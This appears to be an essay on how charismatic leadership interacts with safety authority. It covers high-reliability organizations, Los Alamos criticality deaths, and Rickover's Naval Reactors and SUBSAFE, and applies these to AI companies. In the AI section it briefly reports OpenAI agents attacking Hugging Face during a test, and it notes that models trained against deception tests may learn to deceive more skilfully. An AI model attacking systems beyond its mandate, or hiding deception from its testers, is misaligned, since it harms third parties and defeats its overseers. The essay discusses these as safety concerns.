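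*Does CEO Charisma Matter?* (Agle et al., 2006) collected ratings of 128 chief executives from 770 members of their top management teams. Teams rated their chief executives as more charismatic after the company had performed well, but higher ratings did not lead to better performance later. This is close to Weber's claim that leaders must keep proving their charisma. It also creates a problem for any study of charisma and safety, because a long run without accidents could make a leader seem charismatic, and researchers might then wrongly conclude that charisma had prevented the accidents.

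Barling, Loughlin and Kelloway (2002) studied safety under "transformational" leadership, a style that overlaps with charisma, in which leaders inspire people and act as role models. They asked 174 restaurant workers whether their leaders behaved this way specifically about safety. Workers whose leaders did saw safety as a higher priority in the workplace and reported fewer injuries, and a second survey of 164 young workers gave similar results. The amplification idea predicts this for an inspiring leader who cares about safety. However, the leaders were ordinary supervisors, the workers reported both the leadership and the injuries, and the questions did not cover inspiring leaders who think safety is a distraction. Neither team recorded what happened when someone told a charismatic leader to stop.

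### Injury rates and catastrophes

Most workplace injuries are cuts, strains and falls, and a company can prevent many of them while the risk of a much larger accident grows. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The Baker Panel, an independent group that BP set up afterwards, found that the company had relied on injury rates to judge the safety of its refining processes, and that this had hindered its understanding of the risk. Injury rates can also be low because workers don't report injuries. Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that bonuses tied to injury counts can encourage underreporting, and devotion to a leader could plausibly do the same. A few researchers study more serious accidents instead. Khadivar (2024) examined airline accidents and suggested that long-serving chief executives may improve safety by providing stability and experience, an advantage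 that many founders would share.

Founders tend to remain in charge when their companies have done well, and those who ruined their companies drop out of the data. Adams and colleagues point out that their sample favors successful firms because it starts from the Fortune 500 of 1998 and looks backward. They argue that this would make them underestimate variability, since the most volatile firms are the most likely to disappear. If reckless founders failed early, the same selection would also make founders look safer on average than they are. Researchers can't avoid this problem by randomly assigning founders to companies. Only one of the 80 studies in the Lloyd's Register Foundation review was a randomized trial, and it tested training for leaders.

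Catastrophes are so rare that larger samples of the same kind would still not show whether founders make them more likely. The S&P 1500 covers about 15,000 company-years in a decade, perhaps 1,500 of them under founders. If founders doubled the yearly risk of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the expected number among founder-led companies over the decade would be 0.3, compared with 0.15 if founders made no difference. The most likely number in both cases is zero, so evidence about catastrophes has to come mainly from detailed histories of organizations that had or avoided them.

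## How is authority arranged in organizations that rarely have accidents?

In the mid-1980s the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that had run hazardous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They came to call these high-reliability organizations. Their best-known case is the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, where rank and written procedure govern most of the work, but even the most junior sailor may stop flight operations. Critics doubt that this arrangement explains the safety record. Few of the conditions that supported the arrangement exist at the companies that build the most capable AI models.

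### How the Berkeley group chose its cases

*HRO Has Prominent History* (Roberts, 2003) dates the start of the Berkeley group's work to 1984. The group thought that poor organization had helped cause several recent catastrophes, including the collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City in 1981 and the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984. It looked for organizations that could easily have had a disaster but had avoided one, whereas most researchers started from a disaster and worked backward.

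The researchers chose to study the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that managers from all three met for a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson and concluded that they faced the same challenges. Because there was so little earlier research to build on, the group found questionnaires and formal interviews of little use and relied on intensive case studies.

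The carriers were the most surprising of the three. Utilities and air traffic control depend on long experience and stable teams, but a carrier replaces nearly its whole crew every forty months and half its officers every year, and many of the sailors on deck are about twenty. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe following two carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

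### Who gives orders on a flight deck

Formally, an aircraft carrier is a steep hierarchy whose officers can enforce orders far more severely than any civilian manager can. Regulations and standard procedures cover most tasks. The written guidelines are largely a record of past mistakes, so they forbid actions that have gone wrong before but give little advice on how to do the work well. Sailors learn that from long-serving petty officers through continuous training.

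Even in routine work, officers issue fewer direct orders than the researchers had expected. The units that handle fuel, maintenance, weapons and aircraft plan the next day's flying by arguing with one another, in person and by phone. Each officer resists demands that would compromise their own unit's safety. A superior settles the matter with an order only if the officers reach a deadlock, which is rare.

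According to Roberts, decisions follow the hierarchy during routine operations, but in emergencies and busy periods the person with the relevant expertise makes them, regardless of rank. Senior officers watch and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong.

As an aircraft approaches a carrier, the crew identifies its type, and separate teams in different compartments hand-set the four engines that control the arresting cables to match its speed and weight. If an engine is set for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can pull out the tailhook, and if it is set for too light a one, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. The crew repeats the settings in two other places, and as many as a dozen people listen over the ship's communication net for any departure from the normal pattern. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a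 million settings, without a recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

Rochlin and colleagues report that even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck who sees a hazard has both the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. Officers may later review and criticize the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Protection from punishment matters as much as the authority, because a sailor who expected punishment would hesitate while the aircraft was approaching.

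In Weber's terms this is procedural authority, though the procedure is unusual in allowing rank to be overridden. The sailor's power to stop a landing comes from a general rule that covers anyone who works on the deck, so it does not depend on being liked or admired. Officers also rotate constantly, which forces the ship to run with little dependence on particular personalities, although the researchers note that a strong captain can change both a ship's character and how it operates.

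The rule can still fail when people defer to their commander. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath the Japanese fishing vessel Ehime Maru, killing nine people. Roberts attributes the collision partly to a sonar operator and a control technician who did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. In her account, the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability within hours.

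### Five principles for leaders

Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to turn this research into advice for managers. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* sets out five principles. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *High reliability organizations* (2019), describes what they require in practice:

- Preoccupation with failure: leaders have to welcome bad news and study near misses, including those that did no harm.
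- Reluctance to simplify: they must not dismiss a strange result by filing it under a familiar and harmless heading.
- Sensitivity to operations: they need to know how the work is actually going, which is difficult from a distant headquarters.
- Commitment to resilience: they pay for backups and spare capacity, so that one failure does not disable everything else.
- Deference to expertise: they let the person who knows most about a problem decide, even if that person is a subordinate.

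A charismatic founder could do well on several of these. Paul Graham's "founder mode", for example, fits sensitivity to operations. Deference to expertise is harder for a leader who gained followers by being right when the experts were wrong.

The principles also depend on the leader's willingness to follow them. A leader could adopt all five one year and drop them the next, and nobody in the organization would have the right to object. Little observes that Weick and Sutcliffe do not emphasize the need for a safety executive with real power who is independent of the organization's production and business side, though other writers on high reliability consider such an executive important.

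### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two properties will eventually have an accident, however well people run it. The first, "interactive complexity," means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The second, "tight coupling," means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow also argued that the backups people add for safety make such a system more complex. If Perrow is right, a better arrangement of authority can postpone accidents in these systems but cannot eliminate them.

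The Berkeley group answered that some organizations run systems of this kind and almost never have serious accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) replies that both sides had misclassified the systems. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by its accident rate, which would make his argument circular. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. So engineers deserve some of the credit that the Berkeley researchers gave to organization, and operators of a new technology may not have as much time to correct their mistakes.

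The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a safety device created the danger. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

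Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take such stories as proof of luck or, because somebody did stop the aircraft, as proof of strong defenses. The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation does not show which reading is right either, because even at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of sixty years without one would be about 55%.

Sagan later turned to redundancy, the use of several people or devices for one job in case some fail. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that more guards may produce less security. A single cause can defeat all of them ("common-mode error"), each guard may leave the work to the others ("social shirking"), and managers who feel better protected may take greater risks ("overcompensation"). Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*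 tests these three ideas in a simulation of a simple security system, and the results support two of them.

Redundancy works well against separate, random mistakes, such as one team setting one engine wrongly, which is partly why the Navy puts the carrier's four engines in different compartments with different teams. This partly supports the carrier's defenders, but redundancy works badly when one cause affects every backup, as when cold weather stiffened both the main and spare seals on the space shuttle Challenger.

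### Three reviewers and one leader

Deference to a leader can cause several reviewers to make the same mistake. Suppose three reviewers check a technology for a danger that each misses 20% of the time. If they judge independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that all three reviewers adopt the leader's view in 30% of cases, and that the leader also misses the danger 20% of the time. In those cases, the four people make only one independent judgment. The combined miss rate is (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.008), or about 6.6%. The reviewers now miss about 66 of every 1,000 dangers, compared with 8 if they judged independently, even though no one has become less competent.

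The obvious remedies do little about this:

| Reviewers | Share of cases in which they adopt the leader's view | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each missing 20% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Three, each missing 20% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Ten, each missing 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Three, each missing 10% | 30% | 6.1% |
| Three, each missing 20% | 10% | 2.7% |

Adding seven reviewers, or using three much better ones, barely lowers the miss rate, because nearly all the remaining failures come from cases where nobody thought independently. Cutting deference from 30% to 10% lowers the miss rate by more than half. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers' errors would overlap somewhat even without a leader to defer to, because reviewers also share training, data and assumptions. But the example shows why a company could add safety reviewers every year and gain very little if they all admire the same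 person.

### Did these practices cause the good record?

The Berkeley group picked organizations with good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. Leveson and colleagues object that this method cannot show that the shared practices caused the good records. If aircraft carriers with many crashes had also let junior sailors stop landings, that rule would not explain why other carriers had few, and the group did not study carriers with many crashes. Roberts, one of the field's founders, concedes that most high-reliability research still selects its cases this way.

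Comparisons within the Navy offer a little evidence that these practices matter. The Greeneville collision happened when sailors did not use their power to challenge their commander. On one carrier that the group followed, the Navy cut training by two weeks to save money. The ship had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. However, the researchers already knew the outcomes when they explained both cases.

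According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. This large drop is hard to attribute to any one cause, because the Navy had far fewer aircraft by 2015 and carriers had gained angled decks and better landing systems.

Letting a junior sailor stop a landing on an aircraft carrier also carries little risk. Leveson and colleagues stress that sailors may stop a landing but not order one to go ahead, and that stopping is almost always safe. The sea around a carrier is usually empty, so the pilot can circle and try again. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. Leveson and colleagues therefore doubt the broader advice to let front-line workers depart from procedure when they think best. Workers have both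 prevented and caused accidents by breaking rules, and often no one can tell beforehand which will happen.

They also argue that the Berkeley group confused reliability with safety. A chemical plant can reliably meet its production targets while poisoning its neighbors. In 2001 the oil company BP used high-reliability ideas in a program to increase the "availability" of its refineries, the share of time they could operate. Four years later, there was an explosion at its Texas City refinery. Because the program aimed at uptime, the explosion is weak evidence against the ideas, but it shows how easily a company can adopt them for a purpose other than safety. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

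### Which conditions hold at AI companies?

The organizations in the Berkeley studies had advantages that a company cannot get by copying their rules. They understood their technology well. They could take their time, at least in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather without losing much. Outsiders watched them, and a failure would have had severe consequences for the organization as well as the victims. Rochlin included the last two conditions in his definition, under which such an organization must stay reliable to be allowed to continue, and others notice and criticize any decline almost at once.

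AI companies lack the first condition. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers do not design a model's specific behaviors as they would with ordinary software and that "you're sort of growing it". In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer compares AI companies with mature industries. Engineers in those industries estimate the chance of a catastrophe from years of data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. The carrier's technology did change, and crews had to learn to handle jets while at sea, but major changes came slowly enough for them to learn from experience.

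AI companies also seem to have little tolerance for the high cost of safety. The columnist Parmy Olson estimated in March 2026 that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) compared spending on safety roles to a rounding error beside the money for making models more powerful. Headcount is a crude measure, since a small team with a veto may achieve more than a large one without it. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that companies in the field reward releases and growth, and that safety reviewers lack veto power.

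Outside scrutiny is still developing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that too few organizations are qualified to audit the leading AI companies, but says demand could eventually produce more, as it did for product testing. It also recommends that auditors judge whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses, since a company can have a safety policy without such a culture.

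The fourth condition holds only in part. An AI failure could do far more harm than a crash on a flight deck, but the company responsible may not feel the consequences quickly, or even know that something has failed. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to deceive more skillfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to borrow from nuclear regulation. One would require developers to show that risks stay below set thresholds, and another would have them decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents.

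Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, and in 2022 he called for a detailed written specification of how AI systems should behave. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) that those practices require engineers to know exactly what a device should do, under which conditions, and why it will work. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs new kinds of companies. Byrnes still thinks developers need that depth of understanding, because some systems will have to work the first time.

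Commenters on the essay answered that companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and that engineers could achieve high reliability on narrower tasks. Another commenter suggested Leveson's approach, in which engineers specify the outcomes to prevent and leave most other behavior open. Byrnes replied that a car can be reliable on a dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain.

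Kroll and colleagues argue that established safety science applies to AI despite its novelty, because many disasters arose from rushed schedules, suppressed bad news and misplaced incentives, and AI companies can have these problems whatever their technology. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* by comparing AI developers with the organizations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

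These positions are more compatible than they sound. Byrnes is mostly discussing how engineers establish that a device will work, which requires understanding the device. A rule that lets a junior employee halt a launch requires much less understanding, because the employee needs only a good reason to think something is wrong. AI companies may therefore find it easier to copy how high-reliability organizations distribute authority than to match their low accident rates.

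Even this rule would need adapting for AI companies. Stopping usually leaves everyone safe on a carrier, but an AI company that postpones a release may keep running the model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a test. A useful power to stop would therefore have to cover internal use and testing as well as release.

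Leaders would also have to accept losses before they knew which project would be affected. Kroll and colleagues argue that a junior person's override holds only if the organization has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster, and has agreed to treat certain concerns as decisive without reopening the argument each time. They doubt that appointing an official critic is enough, because experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality.

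## Can a charismatic leader build strong safety procedures?

At least one charismatic leader, Hyman Rickover, built strong safety procedures that outlasted him. He founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, known as Naval Reactors, and directed it for 34 years. The program has never had a reactor accident. But Rickover had advantages that few leaders have, including ample money, a forgiving type of reactor and powerful enemies who would have used any accident to remove him. J. Robert Oppenheimer used his authority at wartime Los Alamos to protect open discussion, which safety depends on, but the laboratory relied on personal skill for some of its most dangerous experiments, and two physicists died in them.

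### Oppenheimer's authority at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was the secret laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) argues that its residents never agreed on whether it was an Army base, a university department, an engineering project or a summer camp. One fence enclosed the Army post, and a second inside it enclosed the Technical Area, which the University of California nominally ran. Oppenheimer was the scientific director, but he reported to General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who commanded the whole bomb project. By May 1945, about half of the laboratory's 2,200 workers were soldiers with technical training who took their daily orders from civilians.

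Los Alamos also grew faster than anyone could organize it. Oppenheimer first guessed that six scientists and a few hundred support staff might be enough, but about 8,750 people lived there by June 1945. The Army officer who took command of the post that year said he could not find a meaningful organization chart.

People in this position cannot settle an argument by citing rules, because they disagree about which rules apply. Thorpe and Shapin think the scientists therefore needed someone who could say what was proper and get others to accept it, and that they turned Oppenheimer into that person by the way they treated him. Few of them had expected him to succeed. One friend said he couldn't run a hamburger stand. When two physicists pressed him to decide who would be in charge of what, he lost his temper and swore at them.

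Oppenheimer had also agreed to make the senior scientists Army officers, and had taken his own enlistment physical. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, physicists who had worked with the military on radar, told him they would stay away if he went ahead. They argued that scientists must be free to criticize people who outrank them. Oppenheimer passed the warning on, and Groves accepted a civilian laboratory. Bacher's acceptance letter still included his resignation, effective the day of any Army takeover. The scientists followed Oppenheimer devotedly after setting these terms.

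The main dispute was over how much each scientist could know. Groves wanted scientists to know only what their jobs required, a system called compartmentalization that he considered "the very heart of security". The scientists thought it would slow the work and cause misunderstandings. In May 1943 the physicist Hans Bethe proposed a weekly Colloquium where staff would hear about work in every part of the laboratory. Groves was disturbed when Oppenheimer reviewed the entire program at the first meeting. They compromised by admitting only people who had science degrees and whom the laboratory had vouched for. Oppenheimer defended the meetings, and colleagues later gave him personal credit for them, although Bethe had proposed them.

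The Colloquium gave staff some of the information needed for a safety check, but it did not give anyone the power to stop an experiment. The compromise also excluded most of the enlisted technicians, on whom the explosives program relied heavily, so many of the people closest to a physical hazard could not attend.

Oppenheimer left others to enforce deadlines. Captain William Parsons, who ran the ordnance work, wanted a committee of "ruthless, brutal people" to push decisions through. In March 1945 the laboratory created one under the physicist Samuel Allison to drive the final stages of the plutonium bomb. Thorpe and Shapin observe that the scientists kept associating Oppenheimer with free discussion and blamed the pressure on his deputies. In an organization like this, a leader can sincerely welcome objections while the staff who might raise them answer to a deputy who has to meet a schedule.

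This account depends on memories because security rules forbade personal journals. Every known description of Oppenheimer as "charismatic" dates from after the bomb worked, and that success may have improved his reputation, as success did for the chief executives whom Agle and colleagues studied. Most of the praise also came from physicists. Seth Neddermeyer, who pioneered the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb, called Oppenheimer "an intellectual snob". The historian Thomas Hughes gives more of the credit to the Army engineers and to industrial companies experienced in huge projects.

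### The deaths of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

A piece of plutonium becomes "critical" when each round of splitting atoms releases enough neutrons to cause another round of the same size. This takes less plutonium if a surrounding material reflects neutrons back into it. To design a bomb, physicists had to measure how close an arrangement was to critical. At Los Alamos they did this by hand, adding reflecting material piece by piece while they watched a neutron counter. If they went slightly too far, the plutonium would release a burst of radiation before anyone could react.

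On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around a plutonium core, alone except for a guard. The counter showed that one more brick would be too many, and as he pulled it away, it slipped from his hand onto the pile. He died in September. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver blade to hold a reflecting shell partly open, when the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. He died nine days later. According to a widely repeated story, the physicist Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept working this way, but despite Fermi's enormous prestige, the warning was only advice.

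*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists the accidents that injured Daghlian and Slotin among dozens at laboratories and plants around the world. Oppenheimer was still director when Daghlian was injured, days after Japan's surrender. He left that October, and Norris Bradbury was in charge when Slotin was injured. The unsafe practice outlasted both the wartime emergency that had justified it and the charismatic director under whom it began.

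After Slotin's death the laboratory stopped doing these experiments by hand and moved the operators a quarter of a mile away, which protected them without requiring a junior physicist to challenge a famous one. The operators still made mistakes. McLaughlin and colleagues list five more accidental bursts from metal assemblies at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1960. Hugh Paxton, who worked at the site in its early decades, recalls in their foreword that the person at the controls during the first burst exclaimed "a disaster!" but that the distance made all five harmless.

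Paxton contrasts these bursts with a serious accident in 1958 at a Los Alamos plutonium plant, where operators had relied on safe working practices instead of shielding or distance. Written rules can fail even when a safety officer tries to enforce them. In December 1968, at the Soviet plant at Mayak, a shift supervisor had two operators draw plutonium solution into an improvised set of containers that the regulations prohibited. A burst of radiation followed, and everyone evacuated. The shift supervisor insisted on going back, and the radiation control supervisor forbade him to enter the room. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving, went in alone and disturbed the container. This caused a larger burst, and the shift supervisor died about a month later.

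Earlier that year two experienced Soviet weapons scientists had died in an experiment much like Slotin's. Their institute's rules required a third specialist in the control room and a radiation safety officer nearby, but they had stayed after hours without either. Soviet investigators blamed overconfidence and haste. Whether or not the two men were charismatic, they had enough experience to think the precautions unnecessary that evening.

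Such accidents have since become rare. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (American Nuclear Society, 2020) says the last one in the United States was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999. It credits written standards, sturdier designs, more oversight, a questioning attitude among staff and other changes. Because these changes happened together, it is unclear from the decline which of them mattered most.

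### How Rickover controlled the nuclear navy

Rickover was an engineering officer who began the Navy's work on reactors for ships in the late 1940s. He was small, rude and widely disliked by other admirals, but he was charismatic in Weber's sense. Edward Beach, a retired submarine captain, writes in the foreword to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan 1990), an official history, that Rickover's inner circle served him "with a rare fanaticism". Duncan worked for years in an office that Rickover provided and concluded that Rickover was a great man, so the book's criticisms of him are more credible than its compliments.

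Rickover personally interviewed every officer who applied for nuclear training and decided whom to accept. He also placed representatives in shipyards and factories who wrote him weekly letters that nobody else read. Contractors called the representatives "Rickover's spies". Their careers depended on Rickover alone, which made it harder for a shipyard manager to hide a problem from him.

Rickover held two posts at once, one in the Navy and one in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for reactors. Duncan describes how the commission post helped him keep checking crews as the fleet grew. By the mid-1960s there were too many nuclear ships for his own staff to test each crew regularly, and as an engineering officer he had no authority over officers at sea. But the commission had a duty to ensure that reactor operators were safe, and his deputy used that duty to set up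 examining boards of nuclear-trained officers, who went aboard each ship at least once a year. Rickover chose every board member and received a copy of each report, so the examiners were independent of the captain they were examining but not of him.

His other main tool was the written requirement. In the program's manuals, "should" meant the same as "shall", so nobody could treat an instruction as a suggestion. On some documents, people who signed for a job certified that they had personally watched it and that the workers had done it correctly. Auditors picked one complicated job in a shipyard and traced every step, from the first work order through the purchase of materials to the final test. The auditors did not eat or drink with the people they were inspecting. At the end of an audit, Rickover flew in and questioned the shipyard commander in front of his staff.

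Although these rules made the program less dependent on Rickover being right about each pipe and valve, it was still subject to his will. A shipyard engineer could cite a requirement against a manager who wanted to save time, but no one inside Naval Reactors could expect to win by citing one against Rickover.

### How Naval Reactors handles disagreement

The best description of the program after Rickover is in NASA (2003), a joint benchmarking report that compared NASA's safety methods with the Navy's. It describes a flat organization in which 25 section heads at headquarters reported directly to the director and usually had no more than two technical levels below them. The heads of field offices and the main contractors spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships wrote to him regularly.

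Most technical decisions go through a process called concurrence. One of the program's two laboratories sends a written recommendation, which it must prepare without first finding out what headquarters would approve. If anyone at the laboratory disagrees, the recommendation has to include that opinion and the reasons for rejecting it. The responsible engineer at headquarters then drafts a reply and sends it to everyone whose field it affects. A pink copy goes to the director at the same time, so the director can see the engineer's view before anyone more senior softens it.

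Each reviewing engineer has to be satisfied that the action is sound both in the reviewer's own specialty and as a whole. If the engineers disagree, their section heads try to resolve it. If that fails, those who still object write a dissent, and the director hears both sides before deciding or asking for more analysis. A project manager worried about cost cannot simply outvote a materials expert.

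Managers in the program must also make sure that someone examines an issue critically even when everyone seems to agree. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Since 1996, more than 5,000 people in the program had attended a three-hour seminar on the space shuttle Challenger that covered the engineering failure and the need to seek out minority views. During tests of a new reactor, representatives of the shipyard, the crew, the laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office must approve procedures unanimously, and any of them can stop an operation that looks unsafe.

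Staff also report very small problems. By 1991, staff at the program's nine land-based training and test reactors had filed about 12,000 event reports. Congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of them and found that most described things like blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training. Organizations where people fear punishment for minor errors usually collect fewer such reports.

Naval Reactors gives its reactor safety section surprisingly little power. The section's head has no project to deliver and is therefore fairly free of pressure over cost and schedule, but the section has no special veto. NASA found that its view counts equally with many others, and that a dispute over safety goes up to the director like any other technical dispute. Bowman wanted every engineer to be responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to specialists. This could easily become an excuse for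 having no check at all, but it is more credible at Naval Reactors because so many engineers must agree before anything happens.

NASA's evidence also has weaknesses. A Naval Reactors official approved the description as accurate, and the visitors learned about the system mainly from briefings by its managers. They did not report how often written dissents changed a director's mind or what happened to the dissenters' careers.

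### The loss of the Thresher and the SUBSAFE program

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe in the engine room had probably burst and that seawater had shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Without the reactor, the submarine could not drive itself to the surface, and the system for blowing water out of its ballast tanks also failed. Some later analysts think an electrical fault came before any flooding.

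Rickover's organization was responsible for the reactor, and other parts of the Navy were responsible for most of the piping. Before the dive, inspectors had tested some of the submarine's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard. Rickover told Congress that his standards should apply to the rest of the submarine, and the disaster increased his influence. But his own rules may also have contributed to it. The reactor's restart procedure was slow because it protected the reactor, and that delay could endanger the crew. The Navy later introduced a faster procedure.

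Beach calls Duncan's treatment of the Thresher "careful" and "defensive", and Rickover's part in it is still open to argument.

Later in 1963 the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to recover from flooding. Before a submarine may dive to its full depth, the Navy must have written proof that the work on these parts met the requirements. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed SUBSAFE certification. Many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines, so SUBSAFE does not account for all of the improvement.

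SUBSAFE divides authority differently from Naval Reactors, where the project officers and the technical experts all report to the same director. In SUBSAFE, the Navy's chief engineer for ships owns the technical requirements, and a separate division checks that everyone has met them. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, may choose only among options that the technical authorities have already accepted. SUBSAFE thus has an independent technical authority, meaning a body that owns the safety requirements, alone may waive them, and does not answer to the program manager.

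The investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia used both Navy programs as models. Naval Reactors works well if its director is careful and technically expert, because the director can overrule everyone else, while SUBSAFE is better protected against a careless manager. SUBSAFE has also kept its good record without a famous founder.

### Intimidation, gifts and the La Jolla trial

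Many of Rickover's methods were abusive. Beach describes Rickover's interviews as legendary for their "invective, unfairness, and personal destructiveness". The applicants were often college-age students facing one of the most senior officers in the Navy, and the conversation seldom touched on nuclear engineering. Rickover's staff had already screened them, and Beach thought those Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If so, the interviews did little to improve the quality of officers and mainly taught young officers, before their first day, that Rickover was in charge.

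Duncan offers some evidence that fear of Rickover did not always silence his staff. One engineer, furious at a tirade, smashed the in-box from Rickover's desk on the floor, and he kept both his job and Rickover's respect. But Beach also says that people who failed to recognize Rickover as the only ultimate authority were likely to lose their jobs, and they would have told Duncan different stories.

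Rickover also resisted outside control. In 1953, when the Navy tried to retire him by refusing to promote him to admiral, his supporters in the Senate held up the whole promotion list until the Navy gave in. He cultivated Congress so carefully that a series of Navy secretaries found him almost impossible to remove. He had no intention of retiring, and Beach writes that he got rid of each potential successor "upon identification". In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him for accepting gifts, mostly from General Dynamics, the parent company of the Navy's main submarine builder. Lehman found no evidence that the gifts had led Rickover to lower his standards.

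The clearest safety failure came near the end of Rickover's career. He personally directed the first sea trials of new nuclear ships, and in July 1981, at age 81, he was running one aboard the submarine USS La Jolla. One test required the crew to throw the engines into full reverse while moving fast underwater. The submarine briefly went out of control and lost depth before the crew recovered. Lehman blamed Rickover's handling of the test, though he already wanted Rickover gone and was not a neutral judge. Still, procedures are supposed to prevent this kind of situation, in which the most powerful person present makes a mistake during a dangerous maneuver. The officers on board had all passed through Rickover's interviews and schools, which must have made it harder to contradict him.

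### Executive Order 12344

The Reagan administration did not renew Rickover's appointment, and he left at the end of January 1982. President Reagan's Executive Order 12344 took effect on February 1. Its stated purpose included "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program" (Reagan Library, 1982). The order turned arrangements that had depended on Rickover's reputation and friends in Congress into the legal powers of an office, an example of what Weber called the routinization of charisma.

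The order gives Rickover's successors much of the independence that he had to fight for. It preserves his dual role by requiring one person to head the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which had taken over the work of the Atomic Energy Commission. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, so a president cannot appoint an unqualified political ally. An officer in the post is nominated for the rank of full admiral. The director reports directly to the head of the Navy and has guaranteed access to the secretaries of both departments and to everyone who operates or maintains the reactors.

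The director's term is eight years, far longer than most military postings. A director therefore has time to learn the job and is likely to still be in office when the results of a bad decision appear. The secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end or extend the term only if both agree, so neither can quickly dismiss a director who refuses to compromise on safety. The fixed term also makes it harder for a director to stay as long as Rickover did.

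Congress strengthened the order in 1984. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the order's provisions remain in force "until changed by law", so a later president cannot cancel them alone. When Congress moved the civilian half of the program into a new nuclear security agency in 1999, it kept the order in place.

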